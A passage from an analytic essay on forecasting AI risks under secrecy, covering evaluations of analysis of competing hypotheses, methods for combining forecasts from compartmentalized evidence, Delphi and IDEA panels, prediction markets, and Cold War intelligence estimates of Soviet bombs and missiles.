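The company's silence and its hiring of sales staff fit all three explanations equally well, so the pool should ignore them, even if the silence feels sinister. Silence would be evidence if this company normally explained its delays. The other three items help distinguish between the explanations. Daily use by staff is six times as likely with a working model as with a faulty one. The specialists' contracts are three times as likely if the model is dangerous as under either of the other explanations. The rival's price cut favors a commercial delay by two to one, but it doesn't affect the ACH score because it contradicts none of the explanations.

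The most likely explanation by ACH score is that the model is dangerous. Bayes' rule gives a different answer if the pool starts from how often companies delay models for each reason. Those starting probabilities are 15% for dangerous, 35% for faulty and 50% for commercial, and the evidence changes them to 30%, 4% and 66%. Most of the disagreement comes from the starting probabilities, which ACH leaves out. If the pool had started by treating all three explanations as equally likely, Bayes' rule would also have put "dangerous" first, at 58%.

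The sixth step is useful with either method. Without the specialists' contracts as evidence, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 30% to 12%, so the pool should find out what those contracts are for. It should also ask who benefits from the leak. If the company might have planted the story to hide a fault, the chance of seeing such a leak about a faulty model could be 40% instead of 10%, which would raise the probability of a fault from 4% to 14%.

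Another weakness of the scoring, which Mandel and colleagues point out, is that analysts who agree about the evidence can still rank the hypotheses differently. Suppose five items count mildly against one hypothesis, at −1 each, and three count more strongly against another. An analyst who rates each of the three at −2 gets totals of −5 and −6 and prefers the first hypothesis. An analyst who saves −2 for flat contradictions rates each of the three at −1, gets −5 and −3, and prefers the second.

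### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues ran the main trial of ACH with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization. They randomly assigned half to take the organization's half-day ACH course and then use the method, while the other half worked however they liked. All the analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common twelve traits were in each. If each trait is treated as independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

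The analysts who used ACH missed these figures by 0.26 on average, and the others missed by 0.21. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but there is no evidence here that ACH helped. Random numbers would have missed by 0.33. Both groups also gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% with ACH and 154% without.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, then went through the same analysts' written work:

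| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Identified all twelve pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

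(Some totals are below 25 because the researchers couldn't trace every analyst's reasoning.) ACH made analysts more thorough and much better at recognizing which traits were informative, but it didn't improve their probability estimates. The neglect of population shares is unsurprising, since ACH has no step for considering them.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which makes more sense. The trial is therefore better evidence about training in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) than about the method as prescribed, but an agency can only train analysts in the method, not ensure that they follow it.

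Simple arithmetic helped more. If an analyst gives four exclusive possibilities 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and subtracting five points from each brings it to 100%. When Mandel and colleagues corrected every analyst's answers this way, the average error fell from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 0.09, 61% below the original error. Averaging the corrected answers of just three analysts achieved most of the benefit.

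The 61% improvement partly reflects how poor the original answers were. An analyst who gave every tribe 25% would have had an error of 0.135, and one who gave each tribe its share of the population would have had an error of 0.095. The researchers found that random numbers improved by a similar amount under the same treatment. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random numbers, so the group did have some knowledge that its members had expressed badly as individuals.

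### Other trials, and what defenders say

One objection to tests that use exact percentages is that real files don't contain them. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, addressed this by giving 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence about whether graffiti suspects belonged to gangs. The evidence included background checks worded as "likely" or "highly likely" and informants with reliability grades. There was no correct answer to score, so the researchers checked whether people's judgments were consistent with each other and with their own reading of the evidence. ACH gave no advantage on any of the tests.

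*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with a method built on Bayes' rule. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary, people's probabilities became less coherent after they used ACH, and the group's average became less accurate. Users also tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. This is a serious fault for AI forecasting, where several alarming reports often come from one briefing. Whitesmith tested ACH on an intelligence scenario in 2019 and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes) nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives.

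Work published in 2024 suggests that the bias is less common among analysts than ACH's designers feared. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, about two thirds weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone. In a companion experiment with 161 people at a British university, those who saw the hypotheses in rows relied less on supporting evidence alone than those who saw them in columns, the layout ACH prescribes.

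Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of twelve core techniques was more favorable, concluding that ACH was effective and had a highly credible evidence base. Mandel and colleagues call this unwarranted, because the early studies were small, often lacked a proper comparison group and rarely measured accuracy. One of those studies, Lehner and Adelman's *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), had 24 participants and found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those with no experience of analysis. Later trials make Coulthart's conclusion look hard to defend.

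RAND reported in 2016 that US agencies did not systematically evaluate structured analytic techniques. In its pilot review, publications that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes and implications than those that didn't. This is mildly encouraging, but analysts who choose to use a technique may already be more careful, and a report can cover many outcomes and still give them the wrong probabilities.

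Many defenders of these techniques say that accuracy is not the main purpose. A table lets a supervisor follow the reasoning, and lets two analysts who disagree find the item they disagree about. This is an advantage under secrecy, because very few people will ever be able to check the work. But a record is useful only if it matches what the analyst thought, and nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached conclusions that didn't match their own tables.

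Lehner and colleagues often heard a broader version of this defense from analysts, who wanted reviewers to judge the process because good analysis can still produce a wrong forecast. But over many forecasts, accuracy is the best evidence of whether the process is good. Experts who rely on their own impressions can be badly wrong. In one study Lehner and colleagues cite, doctors who were 80% certain of pneumonia were right about 18% of the time.

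### Indicators and false alarms

Indicators are events that would suggest a particular hypothesis is coming true. Analysts list them in advance, assign someone to watch for each one, and decide how many have to occur before they raise a warning. For the delayed model, the pool might watch for a sudden limit on which employees can use it, an unscheduled briefing for officials, or a second training run of the same size (which would point to a fault).

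A good indicator is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the others. Analysts find such indicators hard to write. In the trial with the tribes, 18 of the analysts who used ACH proposed 68 indicators between them, and the researchers judged that 27 of these could have supported or undermined the analyst's conclusion, depending on the circumstances.

Long lists also produce false alarms. If the pool watches 20 unrelated indicators, and each has a 5% chance of occurring in any quarter for innocent reasons, there is a 64% chance that at least one will occur that quarter. The chance of three or more is only about 8%, so the pool could wait for three before warning the minister. But indicators are seldom unrelated, and one reorganization at the company could set off four of them in a week.

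Writing down two probabilities for each indicator, as in the table of hypotheses, helps with both problems. If the pool can't estimate how much more likely an indicator is when the model is dangerous, that indicator shouldn't be on the list.

### Team B

An agency can also have competing teams study the same evidence separately and then defend their conclusions against each other. In the best-known case, in 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush agreed to let outsiders with access to the secret evidence challenge the agency's yearly estimates, which critics said understated the Soviet nuclear threat. Two panels studied Soviet air defenses and missile accuracy. A third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims and is the one usually called "Team B".

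Pipes's panel argued that the CIA relied too much on what satellites could count and that it assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

The 1976 Team B panel's criticism of the CIA's assumptions was reasonable, and documents from former Soviet allies have since confirmed that commanders planned to use nuclear weapons early in a European war. Its weapons forecasts were much worse. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. The CIA's own figures were also too high. In 1983 the agency concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976.

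In its worst piece of reasoning, the panel suggested that the Soviet navy might have secretly deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, though it had no evidence that the navy had done so. But if finding evidence of such a system would have made its existence more probable, then looking and finding none must make it less probable, if only slightly. A forecasting pool that treats a company's clean test results as proof of a cover-up makes the same mistake.

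The way officials set up the exercise made such mistakes more likely. They picked members who already thought the CIA too complacent, and a Senate committee later criticized the panel for representing only one segment of opinion. The panel wrote an argument and did not have to give probabilities that anyone could score. Its conclusions reached the newspapers before the end of the year and were used as arguments in a political fight over arms control.

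One exercise isn't enough to show whether competing teams work, but an AI agency could easily avoid these faults. It could divide people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress evenly between two teams, give both teams the same file, and keep them apart until each has written down probabilities for questions that resolve within a year. If one team says 20% and the other 60%, the agency can have them trace the gap to a particular assumption or document.

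### Which techniques are worth the time

The key assumptions check is worth an hour for most AI forecasts. Many of them depend on one or two guesses, such as how long a company will hold a model back, so finding a bad guess can change the forecast by ten percentage points.

The table of hypotheses is also worth drawing up, but without the ACH scoring. The pool should start from how common each explanation is, fill in probabilities instead of ratings, and treat reports that share a source as one item. At least three people should do this separately before anyone averages their answers. Adding a short list of indicators then takes little extra work, because the pool has already considered what to expect under each explanation.

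Training forecasters in probability is probably a better use of time than training them in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that a course of less than an hour improved volunteers' Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years of forecasting tournaments. A half-day ACH course for twelve forecasters would take six person-days, and the trials of ACH give no reason to expect better forecasts from it.

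Competing teams are the most expensive option because a second team needs clearances, access and several weeks of work. The minister might use them once a year at most, for a decision like replacing the water companies' equipment, where a mistake either way would cost far more than the second team.

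## Combining forecasts from people who hold different secrets

Suppose the twelve members of the minister's cleared pool have to forecast whether a company's hidden model could pass the novice trial on the replica substation, but they can't all read the same file. All twelve start at 10%, based on public evidence. Six then read the company's own hacking-test results and raise their forecasts to 30%. The other six read a classified report from a government laboratory and raise theirs to 25%. The average of the twelve forecasts is 27.5%, which is only about half the right answer if the two documents are independent.

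### Multiplying the odds

An average always falls between the forecasts that go into it. Averaging makes sense when people disagree about the same evidence, because some forecasts are probably too high and others too low. But if the company group could also read the laboratory report, it would find another reason for concern and forecast above 30%.

The calculation is easier in odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1/9. A 30% chance is 3/7, so the company file multiplied the odds by 27/7, or about 3.9. A 25% chance is 1/3, so the laboratory report multiplied them by 3. Someone who read both documents would start at 1/9 and multiply by both factors:

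1/9 × 27/7 × 3 = 9/7

Odds of 9 to 7 are a probability of 9/16, or about 56%.

This is right only if the documents are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the model could pass would learn nothing from one document about what the other said. If the laboratory ran no test of its own and its report just summarizes the company's results, the two groups have read the same evidence in slightly different ways, and the answer stays near 30%.

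In most real cases, the evidence in the two documents partly overlaps. Suppose both draw on an earlier test that would multiply the odds by s on its own. Multiplying the two documents' factors counts that test twice, so the person combining them has to divide the product by s.

| Factor from the shared test (s) | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 1 (nothing shared) | 56% |
| 1.5 | 46% |
| 2 | 39% |
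| 3 (the laboratory report adds nothing) | 30% |

The forecasts alone don't show which row applies. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds a normal coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it. A person who sees it land heads should give a 2/3 chance that it has two heads. If two people saw the same flip, their combined forecast should still be 2/3. If they saw separate flips of that coin, both landing heads, it should be 4/5. Their individual forecasts are 2/3 in both cases, so anyone combining them has to find out what each person saw.

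Multiplying the odds fails when secrets matter only in combination. Suppose there are four common makes of water-pump controller. A company knows which make its model can break into, and an intelligence agency knows which make a criminal group wants to attack. If the makes match, the chance of a break-in is 40%, and otherwise it is zero. Knowing only its own secret, each side sees a one-in-four chance of a match and forecasts 10%. No formula can turn two forecasts of 10% into the correct 40% or zero. If officials suspect that two secrets fit together in this way, they need to let one person read both.

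### Extremizing

Most forecasting projects don't know exactly what their members have read, so they use the rougher correction of extremizing. The usual formula turns an average of p into

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

which is the same as raising the odds to the power a. If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that extremizing accounts for evidence that is spread among several people and corrects for random errors, which pull averages towards 50%. For example, a person who should say 98% can be too high by only two points but too low by far more.

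How far to extremize depends on how much evidence people share. In the last year of IARPA's tournament, the Good Judgment Project set the extremizing parameter *a* to 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters' teams, according to Atanasov and colleagues. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) explains that superforecasters often need little or no extremizing because they know a lot and work in groups, so each person's forecast already contains most of what the team knows.

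For the two groups in the example, the usual formula would make the forecast worse. It moves forecasts away from 50%, so with a = 1.5 it turns 27.5% into 19%, even though both documents raised the probability. The correction should instead move the forecast away from the starting probability, as *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) notes. The two documents multiplied the odds by 3.4 on average (the geometric mean of 3.9 and 3). Raising 3.4 to the power a and multiplying the starting odds by the result gives 27% if a = 1, 41% if a = 1.5 and 56% if a = 2. For two groups, a should therefore be between 1 (if they share all their information) and 2 (if they share none). For five groups, it could be as high as 5.

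*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions about how experts' information overlaps, extremizing away from a known starting probability guarantees better results than any method that ignores it. An agency therefore needs a record of how likely everyone thought the outcome was before they read their files.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that choosing the extremizing factor *a* gives forecasters too much freedom. The Good Judgment Project could estimate its values of *a* from 346 questions in earlier seasons. If a pool of cleared forecasters had only twenty resolved questions, its estimate would mostly reflect luck, so it would do better to list its sources and work out how much they overlap.

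### Predicting what everyone else will say

Palley and Soll devised a correction that doesn't require a track record or a list of sources. They ask each person for a forecast and a guess at the average of everyone else's. People with a private reason for concern expect others, who lack it, to be less concerned. The gap between the average forecast and the average guess therefore indicates whether the private evidence supports a higher or lower forecast.

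The simplest version, called minimal pivoting, adds this gap to the average forecast. If the pool's forecasts average 27.5% and its guesses average 20%, the gap is 7.5 points and the corrected forecast is 35%. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) adds the gap twice, which gives 42.5%. Both versions move the forecast toward 56% but don't reach it. Rilling proves that in a large crowd that fits the model, adding the gap twice is the strongest correction of this kind that can't be expected to do worse than the plain average.

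Rilling tried this on data from twelve experiments and beat the plain average in all of them, though in two the difference could easily be chance. The largest gains came when people estimated how often a biased coin lands heads, after some had seen extra flips, with the error falling by 27% in one version. The gains were much smaller for real events. When people forecast the winners of college basketball games, the error fell by 3% in one round of the tournament and by less than 1% in another.

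In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) tested several corrections on 500 true-or-false statements from school science, with 459 participants. On a version of the Brier score that runs up to 100 for perfect forecasts, minimal pivoting beat the plain average by 2.4 points, while extremizing the average with *a* = 2.5 beat it by only 0.4. Their own method did best, beating the plain average by 6.6 points. It gives more weight to people whose forecasts differ most from what they expect others to say, then extremizes the result.

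These results are encouraging, but a cleared pool differs from the groups in the experiments. The method assumes that people know roughly how many others have private evidence. Someone who doesn't know that the other compartment exists will expect everyone else to stay near 10%, which widens the gap and can make the correction too large. Twelve people are also far fewer than the large crowd in Rilling's proof.

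The method is weak for rare disasters too. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, minimal pivoting helped most when the true probability was near 50% and less when it was near 0% or 100%. If forecasts of an AI-assisted power cut average 1% and people guess that the average is 2%, Rilling's formula gives an impossible probability of minus 1%.

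### Why discussion doesn't solve the problem

If the twelve meet in a room to talk, they may still fail to combine what they know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment in which groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president. In some groups everyone read all the information, and most of those groups chose the best candidate. In others, each member read only a few of the best candidate's good points, so a rival looked better to most of them. Few of those groups chose the best candidate, even though their members had together read enough to do so.

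Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because no member has all the information. Groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows and neglect what only one person knows. Tausczik and Boons call this the "shared information bias" in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, which extends the research from small groups to online crowds.

Chance partly explains why groups discuss shared facts more often than facts only one member knows. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, and a fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already think, so the group's first impression lasts.

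In a hidden profile, early agreement is misleading. Suppose four forecasters start at 10% and each has a different piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each says 18%, so they seem to agree and may stop there. But if the four pieces are independent, the odds should double four times, which gives 64%.

Secrecy rules make the problem worse, since the facts that only one person knows are often the ones that person may not mention.

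### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers have developed procedures for getting more information from a group than open discussion does. In the Delphi method, a facilitator collects private estimates and reasons, sends everyone an anonymous summary, and asks for revised estimates. The facilitator repeats this until people stop changing their estimates or the planned number of rounds is complete, then combines the final estimates.

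Keeping the answers anonymous stops people from deferring to the most senior person. Repeated rounds expose misunderstandings, since experts who seem to disagree may have read the question differently. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that, if governments and companies carried on as usual, dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues warn that this figure summarizes what experts believe and is not a calibrated frequency. The definition of catastrophe also covered harms to democracy and privacy, so two experts who gave the same number may have been imagining very different events.

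The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is related to Delphi but shorter. Experts study the question and make private estimates. They then discuss the results and privately make a second estimate. The facilitator combines the second estimates with a formula. To reduce overconfidence, the facilitator asks each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range.

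Both procedures start with private estimates, and there is good evidence for starting this way. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports experiments on Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of companies' earnings. When users couldn't see other people's forecasts before making their own, the consensus was more accurate. The site switched to this "blind" system in November 2015.

### When members can't explain their reasons

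The discussion step assumes that experts can tell one another what they know. If they can't, they can still pass on how much their evidence changed their forecast. Each step of IDEA then needs a change:

| Step | Usual version | Version for separate compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Everyone studies the same background and makes a private estimate | Everyone makes a forecast from public evidence, reads their own file, and makes another |
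| Discuss | Members explain their reasons and question one another | Members say how much their file multiplied the odds, and the facilitator attaches a code to each original source |
| Estimate | Members revise privately | Members revise privately, using the factors and codes they have heard |
| Aggregate | The facilitator averages the revised estimates | The facilitator multiplies the factors from the first step, counting each source once |

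A Delphi panel can make the same changes in writing, with factors and codes in the anonymous summary where the reasons would normally go.

Suppose three forecasters start at 10%. Ana's file multiplies the odds by 4, Ben's by 3 and Chloe's by 2, so their forecasts rise to 31%, 25% and 18%. The codes show that Ana and Ben have both read reports from source K, while Chloe's file comes from source L. The facilitator takes the geometric mean of Ana's and Ben's factors, about 3.5, and multiplies it by Chloe's 2, which gives a combined forecast of 43%. Averaging the three forecasts would have given 25%, and multiplying all three factors as if independent would have given 73%.

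The revised estimates are useful as a check, but the facilitator shouldn't multiply or extremize them. If Ana, Ben and Chloe have all updated correctly, each already forecasts 43%, and adjusting those forecasts further would count the same evidence twice. If their revised forecasts average 30%, somebody probably doubts one of the factors, and it is worth finding out why.

The facilitator needs to know where each file came from but doesn't have to read it. Sometimes the agency won't reveal even the origins. In the opening example, the facilitator would then have to report a range, from 30% if the sources are the same to 56% if they are independent. Because that range includes 50%, a minister who would act at 50% can see that it is worth some trouble to find out how much the sources overlap.

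One weakness of passing on only a factor is that a very large factor can itself reveal a secret, because a file that multiplies the odds by 100 must contain something close to proof. The agency can reduce this risk by using bands such as "weak" (1.5), "moderate" (3) and "strong" (10). The bands make the forecast less accurate, but perhaps not by much. If both groups in the opening example report "moderate", the combined forecast is 50% instead of 56%.

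The more serious weakness is that nobody outside the compartment can check the reasoning. In an ordinary discussion, someone might point out that the company's mock network was unrealistically easy to break into, but members who hear only "3.9" can't notice this. At least two people should therefore read each file and compare their factors before sending them to the facilitator.

### IDEA in AI risk modelling

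SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has used IDEA to estimate how much AI adds to the danger of cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks an attack down into how many groups try it, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts first help estimate these numbers without AI, then estimate how AI would change them.

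The experts can't test a future model, so Murray and colleagues describe it by the hardest task it can do. They might ask how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if it has a model that solves a particular coding problem nine times out of ten but mostly fails at anything harder. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. An analyst can then use a new model's benchmark results to estimate the risk.

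One risk model can take people who understand both AI and cyberattacks a month of part-time work, so the experts make their two rounds of estimates in their own time. Superforecasters join the discussion to question the experts' reasoning. Murray and colleagues also tried panels of simulated experts, whose estimates of how much AI would help attackers tended to be more pessimistic than people's.

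In one test, researchers gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly changing three of them and rewriting the explanations to match. The expert objected to all three. A test with one person and three changes proves little, but an agency could easily copy it to find out whether its reviewers are paying attention.

Murray and colleagues combine the experts' answers with a simulation that repeatedly picks one expert at random and uses that person's numbers. This blends the experts' opinions, much like an average. The method is reasonable here because the experts all get the same background material and mostly disagree about what it means. An agency that used it for people in separate compartments would make the same mistake as averaging 30% and 25%.

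*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 workshop where 22 specialists discussed such methods. Participants thought that experts with deep knowledge of both AI and the danger in question gave the most valid estimates, but that such people were very scarce. They left open whether superforecasters could judge how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that the field relies on expert opinion partly because its tests of AI models are poor, and that relying on opinion too much shifts the uncertainty onto subjective judgment. This is a fair point, because combining forecasts can't make up for a bad hacking test, and better tests would leave forecasters with less to guess.

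### Markets against polls

A prediction market might seem to avoid these calculations, because traders adjust the price as they learn things. The automated market maker that a small market needs usually follows the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. In the Good Judgment Project's version, each share paid $100 if its outcome happened. If traders hold Y "yes" shares and N "no" shares, the price of a "yes" share is

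$100 × e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The number b controls how slowly the price moves. The project set it at 250, so buying 100 "yes" shares in a new market moved the price from $50 to $59.87.

The formula rewards honesty much as the Brier score does. A trader who moves the price from $10 to $30 makes about $27,500 in play money if the event happens and loses about $6,300 if it doesn't. Traders with enough money can expect to earn the most by moving the price to the probability they believe.

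But the traders still need to know whether their evidence overlaps. Suppose the company group trades first and moves the price from $10 to $30. If the laboratory group knows that this trade reflects independent evidence, it should multiply the new odds by 3 and move the price to $56. If it doesn't know why the price rose, it may trust its own forecast of 25% and sell, pushing the price below $30.

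With only twelve cleared traders, trading would also be very thin. The market maker always offers a price, but officials still have to choose b. A low b lets one careless trade swing the price, while a high b prevents even a well-informed trader from moving it far. With b at 250, a trader who spent the project's whole starting allowance of $10,000 could move a price of $50 only to about $66. Researchers disagree about how many traders a market needs. One study found that markets with more than 16 participants were well calibrated, but this market would have at most twelve.

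The best large comparison of markets and polls comes from two earlier seasons of IARPA's tournament, when the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one or the other. Atanasov et al. (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, found that market prices were more accurate than a plain average of poll forecasts. Polls were more accurate than markets when people worked in teams and the researchers combined their forecasts with a formula similar to the one that later beat the ICPM. Polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions, when a minister planning equipment purchases most needs a forecast.

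The market and the poll roughly tied in the later comparison of superforecasters. They were about equally good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but the market's calibration error was more than twice as large (0.021 against 0.009).

*How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, a more recent study by Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi, favors markets. The researchers ran a market in 2023 and 2024 in which about 300 people at a time traded with €10 of real money each. On about 25 forecasts comparable with polls on two public websites, the market had a better Brier score (0.046) than the polls (0.073). However, the questions didn't always match exactly, and about two thirds of the gap comes from one election, Argentina's presidential run-off, which counts twice because the researchers scored both candidates. The study is a good reason not to dismiss markets,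 but it doesn't overturn the results of a randomized trial with 261 questions.

When a pool of forecasters is divided into compartments, a poll's separate records are a more important advantage over a market than its accuracy. A poll records what each person believed before and after reading a file, while a market combines these beliefs into one price. The records let the facilitator correct for a shared source, even one discovered months later.

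### Prices that give secrets away

A market price can also leak secret information. Suppose everyone with a Top Secret clearance can see the market, but only six people are in the compartment that holds the company file. If the price jumps from $10 to $30 on the afternoon of their briefing, hundreds of people can work out that the file contains something that roughly quadruples the odds. A foreign spy among them would learn this without access to the compartment. Rounding the price or updating it once a week would help, but a market can't work unless traders see a price. A poll can keep every forecast sealed and send the combined number only to the minister.

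On public markets, people can also make money from secrets. In January 2026, an account on the betting site Polymarket made more than $400,000 from bets that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power. The account had placed them shortly before US forces captured Maduro. In February, Israeli prosecutors charged a military reservist and a civilian for allegedly using classified information to bet on military operations. AI companies face the same problem, because people bet on the release dates of new models. OpenAI fired an employee in early 2026 for using confidential information on prediction markets.

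Days after Maduro's capture, Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill to ban federal officials from betting on government policy and political outcomes when they have nonpublic government information. US law already barred federal employees from using such information to trade futures and similar contracts.

Bans on insider trading in prediction markets protect secrets, but they also keep some of the best evidence out of public prices. A steady price is not reassuring if everyone who knows about a hidden model is obeying the ban. A sudden jump is more informative, though anyone with a few thousand dollars can cause one in a thinly traded market.

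Insiders may also be able to change the outcome. A manager who has bet that a model won't come out before July could find a reason to delay it. An agency that runs its own market can remove most of this temptation by using play money and barring anyone who controls the outcome. Strijbis and colleagues cite one study in which play money worked as well as real money and two in which real money did better, so the agency might lose some accuracy. In a sealed poll, the manager could still help by explaining the release plan to the forecasters.

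## Estimating a foreign state's secret programme

The minister can ask a domestic company for its test results, and the company has some reason to answer honestly. A foreign government building an AI system to hack water companies won't let outsiders test it, and may lie about it. Intelligence agencies had the same problem with bombs, missiles and biological weapons, and we can now compare many of their old estimates with the truth.

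| Programme | What US analysts expected | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, late 1944 | No bomb in time to affect the war | Correct |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1948–49 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | First test on 29 August 1949 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles, forecast in 1960 for mid-1961 | 50 to 200 on launchers, depending on the agency | About four |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s and 1980s | A suspected treaty violation of unknown size | The largest such programme in history |
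| Iraqi nuclear weapons, before 1991 | No bomb for several years | A large secret effort that analysts had mostly missed |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons, 2002 | A revived programme, with a bomb likely by 2007–2009 | Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 |

### Stalin's bomb and the calcium from Bitterfeld

US analysts' estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became less accurate over time. In October 1946 they expected it between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate five days before the Soviet test in August 1949, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

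The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore. In the winter of 1946–47, a chemical engineer in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that a factory at Bitterfeld was sending the Soviet Union very pure calcium, soon at 30 tons a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, had no plausible use except extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to extract up to 60 tons of uranium. Shipping papers, aerial photographs and laboratory tests all supported the report.

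The analysts saw that the calcium implied two large reactors, but decided that the Soviet Union couldn't have enough ore to run them and kept their late forecast. Soviet miners were already digging usable ore in the Urals. The analysts should have treated the calcium as evidence against the ore surveys. Suppose they were 90% sure of the survey figures, and such calcium shipments were ten times as likely if the figures were wrong. The chance that the figures were wrong should then have risen from 10% to 53%.

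The CIA had the calcium reports in its own files, so compartmentalization didn't cause this mistake, but it may have contributed to another. In 1950, CIA analysts knew of some Soviet spying but still believed it had not helped the Soviet Union build the bomb. According to Burr (2009), spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two. US Army codebreakers had begun reading Soviet cables by 1946, and the first message they decrypted concerned atomic espionage (Warner 2000), but the CIA did not join that project until 1952.

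On 3 September 1949, an Air Force plane picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, and the CIA's director told President Truman about it on 9 September (Burr, 2019, *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*). On 20 September, the director's own analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Burr blames the analysts' lack of contact with scientific intelligence. Secrecy probably contributed, since few people were allowed to know what the Air Force's detection unit did.

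According to a memorandum on the July 1949 estimate, released by the National Security Archive, a US atomic secrecy law limited what the CIA could discuss even with Britain, an ally. The memorandum also says that the analysts assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly, because military planners wanted to be safe. Even so, their predicted date for the first Soviet bomb was nearly four years too late.

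The director later told Congress that the error was only "a few months", but this figure came from comparing the test with the earliest possible date instead of the most probable one. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) makes the same flattering comparison.

The United States had assessed Germany's atomic programme much better than it later assessed the Soviet one. From 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, also controlled all atomic intelligence. In late 1944 his team found papers at Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far behind. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) attributes this success to central control and the Americans' fear of German science. After the war the government scattered the team among several agencies, and few officials thought Soviet scientists were good enough to need urgent monitoring.

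Houghton is persuasive about the neglect. But Groves's team could read the files in Strasbourg because Allied armies had captured the city, and nobody had similar access to laboratories in the Urals. The German success is therefore weak evidence that a single well-run team would have correctly estimated the date of the Soviet bomb.

### Missiles that weren't there

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the United States had a working one, and many Americans concluded that it would soon have far more of them than the United States. In 1960 the CIA forecast 150 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Army and Navy forecast 50, and the Air Force 200, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Their forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700. In September 1961, analysts cut their estimate of current launchers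 to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The State Department reprinted that estimate as *National Intelligence Estimate*.

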